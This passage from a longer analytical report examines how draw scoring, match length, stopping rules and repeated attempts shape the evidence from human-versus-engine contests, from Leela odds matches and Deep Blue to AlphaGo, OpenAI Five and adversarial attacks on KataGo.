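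The developers first used these predictions in 2020, with a setting that changed the value of a draw. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) says the results were disappointing. The setting had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. In Armageddon games between strong engines, White has to win, and its chances were too slim for the setting to help much.

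The 2023 version changes Leela's predictions. The user enters the strength of one side and the gap between the two, and Leela adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to match what players of those strengths would probably achieve. A balanced but complicated position is then rated better for the stronger side than a balanced and simple one. When Leela compares possible lines of play, it therefore favours complications from the first move, before any repetition is possible. The user still sets the value of a draw separately, and can choose ordinary scoring or make a draw as bad as a loss.

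This approach proved especially useful when Leela started a game without one of its pieces. The first public bot for such games used assumed ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for its human opponent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023). Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, observed that the best moves matter much less in these games than creating and keeping tension, even if that means giving up more pawns. Grandmaster David Navara, who won a match against the bot 7–3, had planned to do the opposite by exchanging queens, keeping positions simple, and avoiding weaknesses.

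An engine that searches more deeply normally also finds better replies for its opponent, and it rejects any trap that a perfect opponent would see through. A later refinement, *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), stops improving the opponent's replies once the search has examined them up to a set limit. The engine can then keep improving its own moves while still assuming that the opponent can make mistakes.

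Joshi compared the two methods in games where the engine started without its queen against a fixed opponent. With 800 positions searched per move, the ordinary search won 35% and the new one 58%. With 20,000 positions, the ordinary search fell to 25% and the new one rose to 82%. The ordinary search did worse with more computing power because it chose moves suited to a much stronger opponent. Joshi reports that the change gained Leela's bots about 150 Elo points against humans online.

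### Rook odds in Jerusalem

On November 29, 2025, 19 players at the Jerusalem chess club each played two games against Leela under conditions designed to make them take the games seriously. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook and used a network trained for such games. The organisers paid prize money for draws as well as wins. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results of the rook-odds games.

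| Opponents | Games | Leela wins | Draws | Human wins | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

How well the humans seem to have done depends heavily on how draws are counted. They won 16% of the games, scored 29% of the points, and avoided defeat in 42%. These figures also depend on draws having earned money. A player who was a rook ahead but short of time could repeat moves and take a guaranteed prize. A prize for wins only would have removed that option, and the eight draws would have become an unknown mix of wins and losses.

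Drawing was also easier than winning. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, calculates an accuracy score by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. Even with an extra rook, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, while players who drew scored up to 94% and some who lost reached 90–92%.

Leela performed almost 100 points better against titled players than against the field as a whole. The Leela operator who wrote up the event, and whose home computers ran the engine, suggests that draws explain the difference. Leela's settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50% when Leela starts without a rook. If the opening goes well for such an opponent, Leela's estimated chance of losing is higher than its chance of winning, so it often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger players continue and give Leela a chance to win. On this account,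 Leela loses half-points to the players it was most likely to beat.

The operator describes this as normal for Leela's odds bots, which had played about a million games by then, but the Jerusalem scores alone give the explanation little support. Excluding games against titled players, Leela won nine, drew three and lost two of 14, for a performance rating of about 2210. The weaker players drew 21% of their games, compared with 29% for the titled players. If early repetitions had caused most of the gap, the weaker players should have drawn more often than the titled players.

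With 17 games in one group and 14 in the other, luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 115 points between the two ratings. The actual difference was about 210, and the players' ages may account for some of it. Twelve of the 17 players who received rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their official ratings. If the underrated players were mostly in the lower group, Leela's rating against that group would be too low even if nobody had accepted an early draw.

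### Draws in two older matches

In 2018 grandmaster Andrew Tang, a specialist in very fast chess, played 44 games against an early version of Leela with no pieces removed. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* records one win, six draws and 37 losses. Three of his four points came from draws. He lost all six games in which each player had at least five minutes. His first three draws came in games with one minute per player, and the other three draws and the win came in a final session played mostly with 15 seconds per player.

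Tang's draws in the one-minute games depended on fortresses, which are defensive positions that the stronger side can't break down. Leela could not offer or accept a draw, so he had to keep each fortress intact until the 50-move rule ended the game. Two of these games lasted more than 160 moves. A win-only format would have given him no reason to attempt such impressive defence.

Tang's one win came after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move and lost its queen to a simple tactic. Lichess estimated that Leela would have avoided the mistake with a quarter of a second. Tang's overall score matched a rating 400 points below Leela's, but his draws and win show how he fared when neither side had much time to think.

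In checkers, draws can dominate a match between the best players. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, had lost only a handful of games in four decades when he met Chinook, a program built by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta. In their 1992 match in London, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. In a second match in Boston in 1994, the first six games were all drawn. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the title without winning a game in the match.

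The table shows the human side's score in three contests under each draw value. It leaves out the second Tinsley match because that match was never finished.

| Human side | Wins–draws–losses | Games won | Half-point score | Games not lost | Average under 3-1-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem players, a rook ahead | 5–8–18 | 16% | 29% | 42% | 0.74 |
| Tang | 1–6–37 | 2% | 9% | 16% | 0.20 |
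| Tinsley in 1992 | 4–33–2 | 10% | 53% | 95% | 1.15 |

The Jerusalem players did better against their machine than Tinsley did against his if only wins count, but Tinsley was far ahead if draws earn any credit. The contests differ in much besides scoring, and the figures don't allow for how anyone would have adapted to a different rule.

In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so even a perfect player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. A test that counts only wins against a near-perfect opponent would fail almost everyone, including a contestant that never made an error. The six draws in Boston are strong evidence that both sides were very good, but almost no evidence about which was better.

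### Sharing a draw in Diplomacy

In a game for more than two players, the value of a draw also depends on who shares it. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 wins outright. If nobody does, the players can agree to a draw, which under the standard rules is shared equally by everyone who still has pieces on the board.

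Splitting a draw equally makes survival very valuable, because a player with a single supply centre gets as much from a three-way draw as an ally with 16. The larger players have a reason to eliminate the smallest before agreeing to a draw, since each survivor gets a third of a win from a three-way draw but only a quarter from a four-way draw.

Some tournaments and online leagues instead use a sum-of-squares rule, which divides the square of each player's number of centres by the total of all the squares. Suppose four players remain, with 12, 8, 8 and 6 centres, and one of the players with 8 captures all six centres of the smallest. The player with 12 still has 12, but their score for a draw falls from about 47% to 36% under sum-of-squares, whereas it rises from 25% to 33% if the survivors share the draw equally.

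| Centres held | Leader's equal share | Leader's sum-of-squares share |
|---|---|---|
| **12**, 8, 8, 6 | 25% | 47% |
| **12**, 14, 8 | 33% | 36% |

Under equal shares, the player with 12 should welcome the elimination and might help cause it. Under sum of squares, the same player should defend the smallest power, since a rival's growth reduces everyone else's share. An observer might see protecting a weak neighbour as loyalty or as poor play, depending on which rule they had in mind. If only outright wins scored, neither draw would be worth anything, and players would have more reason to betray an ally for a small chance of reaching 18.

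Meta's Cicero, a system that combined a language model for negotiation with a planning program, played 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people in 2022. The league scored the games by sum of squares and gave the whole point to anyone who won outright. Cicero averaged 25.8%, while its human opponents averaged 12.4%. With seven players sharing one point, equal players would average 14.3%. The result is good evidence that Cicero could build and keep a large position over many games, but less direct evidence of how often it could win outright, because a player can earn a high average from large shares of drawn games.

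## How long a match lasts

The stronger side is more likely to win a longer match, but its advantage grows slowly with the number of games. Suppose a player wins 60% of games against an opponent, with no draws, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. In a best-of-three match, the player can win the first two games (0.6² = 0.36) or split them and win the third (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.288). The player's chance of winning the match is therefore 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single game.

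| Match | Wins needed | Chance that the 60% player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 1 | 0.600 |
| Best of 3 | 2 | 0.648 |
| Best of 5 | 3 | 0.683 |
| Best of 7 | 4 | 0.710 |
| Best of 41 | 21 | about 0.90 |

These figures apply only to decisive games, and a match with many draws can have very few of them. The next table shows the same player, who wins 60% of decisive games, in ten-game matches with different shares of draws.

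| Share of draws | Average number of decisive games | He wins the match | Tie | He loses the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5 | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| 80% | 2 | 46% | 28% | 25% |

If 80% of games end in draws, a match needs an average of 35 games to produce seven decisive ones. The draws still show that the players are close. A player who wins 60% of decisive games but draws 80% of all games has an expected score of only 0.52 per game, a lead of 14 Elo points.

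Only five of the 14 games in the 2024 world chess championship produced a winner. Ding Liren and his challenger, Gukesh Dommaraju, had won two each when the score reached 6–6 (*Ding Liren Strikes Back To Beat Gukesh In Perfect Game 12*, 2024). Gukesh then won the last game and took the title 7½–6½ (FIDE, 2024). The match gave about as much evidence of who was stronger as a best-of-five that went to the final game.

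### Playing every game or stopping early

In a match of fixed length, the players complete every scheduled game. As in Boris's match, the leader can settle for draws while the trailing player has to take risks, but some games may remain after the match is decided. In April 2026, the American grandmasters Hans Niemann and Awonder Liang played 12 games in Paris. ChessBase's *Niemann convincingly beats Liang in Paris* reports that Niemann won three games and lost none, and that the tension seemed to fade after the ninth game. He was then leading 6–3 and needed only one more draw to win the match. The last three games were drawn.

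Niemann's score over nine games implies a lead of 120 Elo points, and his score over all twelve implies 89. The extra games may have corrected for a lucky start, or Niemann may have stopped trying to win by then.

A best-of-n match ends as soon as one side can't be caught. Until then, each side has the same incentives and the same chance of winning as in a match of fixed length. Stopping early avoids games that can't change the result, but it also loses some evidence. If our 60% player plays many best-of-seven matches, they last 5.7 games on average, and his average share of wins per match is 61.9%. This is slightly too high because one-sided matches, which are short, count as much in the average as long ones. Dividing his total wins by his total games removes the bias.

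The likelihood ratio needs no such correction. It depends only on the games played, as long as the decision to stop depended only on their results. But calculating it requires the full score, not just the winner. A player who wins 60% of games is 2.45 times as likely to win a best-of-seven match as one who wins 40%. For a 4–0 win the ratio is 5.1, and for a 4–3 win it is only 1.5.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

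In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in New York. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and they drew three. Its score of 58.3% implies that Deep Blue was 58 Elo points stronger.

Six games are too few to establish a lead as small as Deep Blue's over Kasparov. A rough 95% interval for Deep Blue's expected score runs from 31% to 86%, or from 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. Even this interval is too narrow, because six games give only a crude estimate of how much the results vary. Assuming that half of their games would end in draws, a Deep Blue stronger than Kasparov by any amount would be at most 1.2 times as likely to produce the match result as one equal to him.

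Individual moves can also decide a close match. In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position that later analysis showed he could have drawn by checking the enemy king forever. In the fifth, he agreed to a draw after missing a win. Changing either result would have made the match 3–3, and changing both would have given it to Kasparov by 3½–2½, with the same implied gap of 58 points in his favour.

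This exercise is unfair to Deep Blue, since it corrects only Kasparov's mistakes. He could have drawn the second game only because the machine had just moved its king to the wrong square. The later games might also have gone differently. With the score level before the last game, Kasparov chose a dubious opening, hoping that a computer would not sacrifice a knight without an immediate gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice and won in 19 moves. If Kasparov had been leading, he would have needed only a draw and might have chosen a safer opening.

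Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in their first match in 1996, so he leads 6½–5½ over all twelve games. But IBM upgraded the machine between the matches, so the earlier games are weak evidence about the 1997 version. The 1997 result is much better evidence that Deep Blue played at roughly Kasparov's level than that it was the stronger player. A program rated 400 points below him would have scored 3½ or more in less than one match in a thousand.

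### AlphaGo's matches with Lee Sedol and Fan Hui

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, 4–1 in Seoul. The scoring included a half-point that ruled out ordinary draws, so the player leading the match could not play safely for a draw. At any match score, the best plan was to maximise the chance of winning the current game.

A 95% interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning a game against Lee runs from about 28% to 99%. A program at the lower end would win at least four of five games only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would lose at least one of the five only 2.5% of the time. AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to more than 900 points stronger.

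AlphaGo had won the match after three games, but the players completed all five. If they had stopped at 3–0, Lee would not have won the fourth game, and the evidence for AlphaGo would have looked stronger. A 3–0 score is 4.1 times as probable from a program that wins 80% of its games as from one that wins 50%, while a 4–1 score is 2.6 times as probable.

Lee still had a financial reason to win, since he earned $20,000 for each win on top of a $150,000 fee, but money was no longer his only motive. The rules called for a random choice of colours in the last game. Lee, who had just won as White, asked to play Black because a win with Black would be "much more valuable". DeepMind agreed, and he lost. A loss under conditions that a player chose for the challenge is weaker evidence against him than a loss under the original rules.

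The uncertainty about AlphaGo's superiority did not last long. A later version, which DeepMind considered much stronger, won 60 consecutive online games against professionals around the end of 2016. If its chance of winning was the same in every game, the lower end of the 95% interval for that chance was 94%.

Five months before the Lee match, AlphaGo played the European champion, Fan Hui, in London. It won five formal games 5–0 and five faster, informal games 3–2. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. The table compares a program that wins 80% of its games with one equal to its opponent, assuming the time limit makes no difference.

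| Games counted | AlphaGo's score | Likelihood ratio for 80% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 5–0 | 10.5 |
| Informal | 3–2 | 0.66 |
| All | 8–2 | 6.9 |

An advocate for either side could have picked a favorable row after seeing the results. A program evenly matched with its opponent would sweep a given set of five games about 3% of the time, but it would sweep at least one of two sets about 6% of the time. Naming in advance which games count keeps the chance of a lucky sweep at 3%. DeepMind held the match in private and announced it three months later, so outsiders had to trust its account of what the sides had agreed.

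The agreement settled who won, but the informal games are still useful evidence, and anyone assessing AlphaGo's strength at both speeds should use all ten games. Fan may have been better suited to faster games, but the results are only weak evidence of that. If AlphaGo's two losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22% of the time.

### First to six wins

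A third kind of match continues until one side has won a set number of games, and draws don't count, so a leader can't protect a lead by drawing until the games run out. Each player should choose the style that wins the largest share of decisive games. If the odds of each style are fixed, this is the same style at every score.

A race to a set number of wins removes the advantage a weaker player can gain by changing styles. The player in Anselmi and Gaujal's first example wins 43% of decisive games with bold play and 37.5% with cautious play. In a match with a fixed length of two games, she is more likely to win than to lose. In a race to two wins, her best strategy is to play boldly throughout, which wins the match only 40% of the time. As in matches without draws, a weaker player can't be the favourite, however long the race.

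The drawback is that the match may last a very long time. Two equal players need an average of 9.3 decisive games before one of them has six wins. If five games in six are draws, the average match lasts about 56 games. In 1981, Anatoly Karpov won a world championship match under this rule in 18 games, ten of them draws.

Karpov's next title match, against Kasparov, began in Moscow in September 1984. He led 4–0 after nine games, and the next 17 ended in draws. Under the older format of at most 24 games, those results would have given Karpov the match after game 21, by 12½–8½. Under the six-win rule, draws used up Kasparov's energy but did not bring him closer to defeat, as they would have under the older format. A trailing player who expects to learn faster or tire more slowly than the opponent has good reason to keep drawing.

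Karpov won again in game 27 and needed one more win, but Kasparov won games 32, 47 and 48. In February 1985, after five months of play, FIDE president Florencio Campomanes stopped the match, citing the players' health. Karpov was leading 5–3, with 40 draws. They started again at 0–0 later that year in a match of 24 games, which Kasparov won 13–11.

Many people thought Campomanes had rescued Karpov, but *The Termination* (Winter, 1988) describes a growing group of critics, including Tim Krabbé, who doubted that Kasparov had been treated unfairly, since he was still two wins behind. Kasparov needed three wins before Karpov got one. If the players were equal, his chance of winning the match was 12.5%. If he was now winning 60% of decisive games, it was 22%, and he would have needed to win about 79% of them for an even chance. That was possible, because Karpov looked exhausted and had not won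 for 21 games, but restarting at 0–0 was still generous to Kasparov.

Before game 48, Campomanes proposed a limit of eight more games. Kasparov, then trailing 5–2, objected that he would have to win every second game while Karpov could play for a win without risk. The limit would have made draws valuable again, but only to Karpov.

Stopping the match also affects what its score can reveal. A player who wins 60% of decisive games is 2.25 times as likely to lead 5–3 as one who wins 40%. That calculation is sound if Campomanes based his decision on the results. If he acted because one player was visibly collapsing, his decision is also evidence about how the unplayed games would have gone, and the score omits that evidence.

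### Liang against Leela

In December 2024, Liang, then ranked 42nd in the world, played a match under the six-win rule against a Leela bot that started each game without a knight. The official announcement, *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (Marcogio9, 2024), set an initial time limit of ten minutes per game plus five seconds per move, with possible changes after each pair of games. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who prepared the bot's openings, wrote in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that Liang could request a new time limit "based on results".

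Leela won the match with six wins, one loss and seven draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives a separate score for the games played with three minutes plus two seconds per move. Subtracting that score from the total gives the score for the other games.

| Time limit | Liang's wins–draws–losses | Liang's score | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 0–4–6 | 20% | −241 |
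| Other limits | 1–3–0 | 62.5% | +89 |
| All games | 1–7–6 | 32% | −130 |

All six of Liang's losses came at the fast limit, where Leela's advantage in speed matters most. If the losses had fallen at random among the 14 games, this would have happened about 7% of the time. The overall score combines two different contests in proportions that depend on when the time limit changed, so a gap of −130 points may not describe Liang's chances at any time limit.

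The option also makes the limits harder to compare. Suppose a player wins half of his games at every time limit. He plays two pairs of games and changes the limit after the first pair only if he lost both. Over many such matches, his average score will be 44% at the first limit and 50% at the second, so the change will appear to have helped. If he instead changes the limit after a good start, the first limit will look better than it is. Fatigue can add to the difference, because the games at the second limit come later.

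Liang's loss would be stronger evidence against him if he had used the option only to improve his chances, since he could have chosen the conditions that suited him best. But players have other reasons to choose fast games. In a post quoted later in the forum thread (Brunetti and Kaufman, 2024), Kaufman complains that few strong grandmasters would spend time on slower games, "instead preferring to lose at blitz". Leela Chess Zero gives no reason for the change in Liang's match. The result is therefore good evidence about Leela's strength in very fast games but weak evidence about how Liang would have done at the original limit.

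For the bot's next match, against grandmaster Joel Benjamin in January 2025, the organisers scheduled eight games, all with the same time limit. Setting the number of games in advance also prevents a match's length from depending on a player's mood. Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, planned to play three games against the knight-odds bot. He won the first and lost the next two, scoring 33%. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that he went on to play 16 games and scored 12.5%.

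### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A match can also continue until the evidence reaches a level the organisers chose beforehand. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War, and Stockfish's developers use it to decide whether a proposed change makes the chess engine stronger.

The testers first name two possible strengths and the error rates they will accept. Let α be the chance of calling a weak contestant strong, and β the chance of calling a strong one weak. After every game they update the likelihood ratio, and they stop when it leaves the range between two limits:

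- At or above (1 − β)/α, they conclude that the contestant is strong.
- At or below β/(1 − α), they conclude that it is weak.

If both error rates are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Any sequence of games that ends at a ratio of 19 or more is at least 19 times as probable from a strong contestant as from a weak one. A strong contestant produces one of these sequences about 95% of the time, so a weak one can do so at most about 5% of the time.

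The contestant from the start of the report wins either 55% or 45% of its games. The test ends when either side leads by 15 wins, which takes about 136 games on average. A match of fixed length would need about 270 games for the same error rates. If the contestant instead wins exactly half its games, neither of the named strengths is right. The test then takes 225 games on average and is equally likely to reach either conclusion.

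A first-to-six match doesn't control the evidence in this way. It can end at 6–0, with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 between these two strengths, or at 6–5, with a ratio of 1.2. The *jūbango*, a historical ten-game Go match in Japan, came closer to Wald's rule, because a player who fell four wins behind had to accept new terms of play that acknowledged a lower rank.

The sequential test also limits false positives from repeated checking. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every game, and stops as soon as it passes at the 5% level, will eventually find a "significant" difference between two equal players. In the sequential test, if the two strengths being compared are named in advance, a contestant with the weaker strength has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 in its favour.

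Engines can play as many games as needed. Chessdom describes a 100-game match in which Leela trailed Komodo by three points but finished eleven ahead, and notes that developers regularly use tens of thousands of games to test a change. Developers also have to allow for the openings. *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* records a pair of games from one championship match, both won by White. When engines swap colours in the same opening, a pair like this gives each engine one win, so the two decisive games favour neither.

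People can't play nearly as many games. At these error rates, a test to distinguish an 80% chance of winning from a 50% chance would have required AlphaGo to win five more games in a row after its 4–1 score against Lee. A test between winning 60% and 40% of decisive games would have required Karpov and Kasparov to play until one of them led by eight wins. At their rate of draws, that would have taken about 220 games on average if one player won 60% of the decisive games.

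## Open challenges and repeated attempts

An open challenge lets many people try, and try again, until one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A player with a 1% chance of winning each game has about a 10% chance of at least one win in ten games, 63% in 100 games, and 99% in about 460.

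ArnieChipmunk, a chess Candidate Master, wrote on Lichess about needing almost 100 attempts to beat the Leela bot that starts without a rook. If the other games were all losses, that record would put the player nearly 800 Elo points below the bot, even with the extra rook, a gap that someone who saw only the winning game would miss.

Many people making a few attempts each can have the same effect. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the knight-odds bot, without a win, before Nakamura played 16 games against the same version. He won his first game, and Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that he kept playing in the hope of a second win but did not get one. A prize for the first win would have gone to Nakamura after that first game, although these players together won only one game in 96.

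### The queen-for-knight prize

In March 2026, Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first eligible player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games against a Leela bot within 16 hours. Leela played White without a queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Entrants needed a title and an established Lichess blitz rating above 2500. A player who failed could try again.

Kaufman's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the results of games in which each player at first had three minutes, or a similar limit, for the whole game. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman added one second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower limit. The main entrants were three grandmasters, nine international masters, and a national master known online as Chess-Network.

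Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize after several days, scoring 20–14 in total despite a losing record on his first day. International master Felix Xie came closest of the others, with 25–32. The table also includes the best result from the first few days, by international master Kacper Drozdowski. For each player's scoring rate, it shows the chance of passing in a single block of 30 games, assuming no draws.

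| Player | Time per player | Score | Implied Elo gap | Chance of passing in one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | 20–14 | +62 | 79% |
| Xie | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | 25–32 | −43 | 19% |
| Drozdowski | 3 minutes, or a similar limit | 8–22 | −176 | 0.2% |

Xiong doesn't seem to have needed many attempts. If he played all 30 games of his winning block, only four of his 34 games fell outside it. His score is still weak evidence that he was better than the bot at these odds, since a player of equal strength would win at least 20 of 34 decisive games about 20% of the time.

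He was also the best of at least 13 players, and the best score in a group is usually partly due to luck. If all 13 had a 40% chance of winning each game, each would pass in a single block only 10% of the time, but at least one would pass 73% of the time. Xie scored about 44%, but the others scored below 40%, most of them far below, and Xiong had one of the highest blitz ratings of anyone who entered. Skill therefore explains who won better than luck does, even if he was a little lucky to score 20–14.

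Players said that draws were fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually allow a repetition when it was still far behind, but that draws generally didn't help them win the prize. That is true for a player who is level or behind, since 30 draws give a score of 15–15, which isn't enough to win. But draws can help a player who is ahead. Suppose she wins 45% of the games she plays to win, loses the rest, and can draw whenever she likes. If she plays to win until she is one game ahead and then draws the remaining games, she will win the prize 76% of the time, compared with 23% if she never draws. Most entrants were never in a position to use this plan, and no human can count on 20 draws in a row, but requiring a plus score over a fixed number of games does reward it.

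Some people doubted that such fast games proved anything. Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that players make simple oversights far too easily at this speed, and asked for games of at least 30 minutes (Whittington, 2026, in *Queen for Knight challenge*). Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for a modest prize, and that undetected cheating becomes more likely as games get longer. He expected the bot's performance rating to be several hundred points lower at long time limits. The prize is therefore a useful measure of the bot's strength in blitz, which was one of Kaufman's aims, but not of how it would do against someone with time to think.

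### How retries weaken a pass

A player who never draws needs at least 16 wins to pass in a block of 30 games. If she wins 45% of her games, which is close to Xie's scoring rate, her chance of passing is 0.23. If she wins 55%, it is 0.64. The next table shows how these chances change if each player may try several separate blocks and needs to pass only once.

| Blocks allowed | 45% player passes | 55% player passes | Likelihood ratio from a pass |
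|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 64% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 41% | 87% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 93% | over 99.9% | 1.1 |

With ten attempts, almost everyone near the required standard will pass, so a pass barely distinguishes the two players and a failure becomes more informative. The weaker player is about twice as likely as the stronger one to fail in a single block, but about 48 times as likely to fail in all five of five blocks. This assumes the player was trying to win throughout.

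The chance of passing is higher still if a block can start at any game. Sixty games contain two separate blocks of 30, but 31 if blocks can overlap, so a good run in the middle could pass even if neither half does.

The full record of games solves the problem. Suppose a player scores 12–18 in each of four blocks and then passes the fifth with 16–14. Knowing only that she passed within five blocks gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favour of the stronger player. Her total score of 64–86 favours the weaker one by about 80 to 1.

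These calculations assume that every attempt is equally difficult, but players can improve with practice. Xiong said that his earlier games against the bot that starts without a queen had helped him, and most players in the slower games had already practised at the faster time limit. If a player passes on the fifth attempt because she has learned how to beat the bot, her last block is better evidence of her present ability than all her attempts combined. A good way to check is to ask her to play another block after the prize is no longer available.

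### Ten wins and an overall lead

For the next challenge, Leela started without either knight, and Kaufman changed the pass criterion. The $300 would go to the first player with at least ten wins and an overall plus score, counting every game from March 21, 2026 onward. Players could continue for as long as they liked, but their early losses would still count.

The same player, who wins 45% of games with no draws, can pass in two ways. She passes immediately if she reaches ten wins before ten losses. This is equivalent to winning at least ten of the first 19 games, which has a probability of 0.329.

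Otherwise she reaches her tenth win with L losses, where L is at least 10, and she must gain L − 9 more games than she loses to take the lead. Her score now moves up or down by one after each game, a process that mathematicians call a random walk. The chance that she ever gains one game is r = p/(1 − p), or 0.45/0.55 = 0.818, by the same argument that gave the success rate of the catenaccio plan. The chance that she ever gains L − 9 games is r^(L−9). To find the total probability of passing after a late tenth win, multiply this by the probability of each value of L and add the results:

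Σ C(L + 9, 9) · p^10 · (1 − p)^L · r^(L−9), for L = 10, 11, 12, …

Here C(L + 9, 9) is the number of orders in which the nine earlier wins and L losses can occur. Substituting for r swaps p and 1 − p in the formula and leaves one factor of r in front. The sum is therefore r times the chance that a player who wins 55% of games loses ten before winning ten. Her opponent wins 45% of games, so that chance is again 0.329, and the sum is 0.818 × 0.329 = 0.269.

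Altogether, she passes with probability 0.329 + 0.269 = 0.598, or about 60%. Nearly half of that comes from being able to play on after falling behind. The table compares this with one block of 30 games.

| Chance of winning each game | One block of 30 games | Overall lead with ten wins, unlimited play |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 31% |
| 45% | 23% | 60% |
| 50% | 43% | 100% |
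| 55% | 64% | 100% |

An equal player will eventually pass under the new rule, although the wait can be extremely long. The 45% player's 60% chance of passing is between her chances with three separate blocks (55%) and with four (65%). Adding blocks would keep raising her chance towards certainty, but under the new rule her earlier losses limit it, however long she plays. If a player wins either 45% or 55% of games, a pass favours 55% with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, which is lower than the ratio for a single block but higher than for five.

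The ten-win requirement also rules out winning one game and drawing the rest. Draws change neither the number of wins nor the difference between wins and losses. They only take up time, which matters because another player may win the prize first.

Kaufman expected that only a grandmaster who had been rated above 2700, or someone equally good at blitz, would succeed. He considered the handicap slightly larger than queen for knight. Drozdowski had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games with an extra second per move, so the challenge gave each player only three minutes, with no added time. Kaufman planned to restore the extra second if several leading blitz players failed. Neither he nor the Leela Chess Zero project seems to have published the outcome. Leela Chess Zero won one game, lost one and drew three with the same handicap in the longer games at Jerusalem, but those five games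 are weak evidence of how a three-minute challenge would end.

### Finding one weakness in a Dota bot

Repeated attempts also let people search for a particular weakness. In August 2017, an OpenAI bot beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. In the full game, teams of five try to destroy each other's base with the help of computer-controlled soldiers. OpenAI then let other people play the bot, and some found tricks that beat it. In one, the human lured the bot's soldiers into chasing him around the map until the bot, without their support, lost its tower.

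OpenAI ran a much larger test in April 2019 with OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side game with a restricted choice of characters. It had just beaten OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The public could play against it for a few days in the OpenAI Five Arena, where 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams.

Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so 13 were repeat wins. If every team had played two or three games with the same small chance of winning each, the expected number of repeat wins would be well below one. The successful teams must have been much stronger than average, played much more often, or found methods that worked repeatedly. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate doesn't show which. It is a good estimate of how OpenAI Five would do against another team drawn from the same public, but not against the best of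 the 29.

### Attacks on KataGo

Researchers can search for weaknesses by training a program, which can make far more attempts than a person can. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally train by playing themselves, but this attacker played fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

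The first attacker beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which would take a good home computer over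 an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

On the Elo scale, a 97.3% score would put the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo. But the attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weak one. The wins over KataGo therefore show almost nothing about the attacker's ability beyond how well it plays against KataGo.

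People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack on several other leading Go programs.

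### Go defences since the attack

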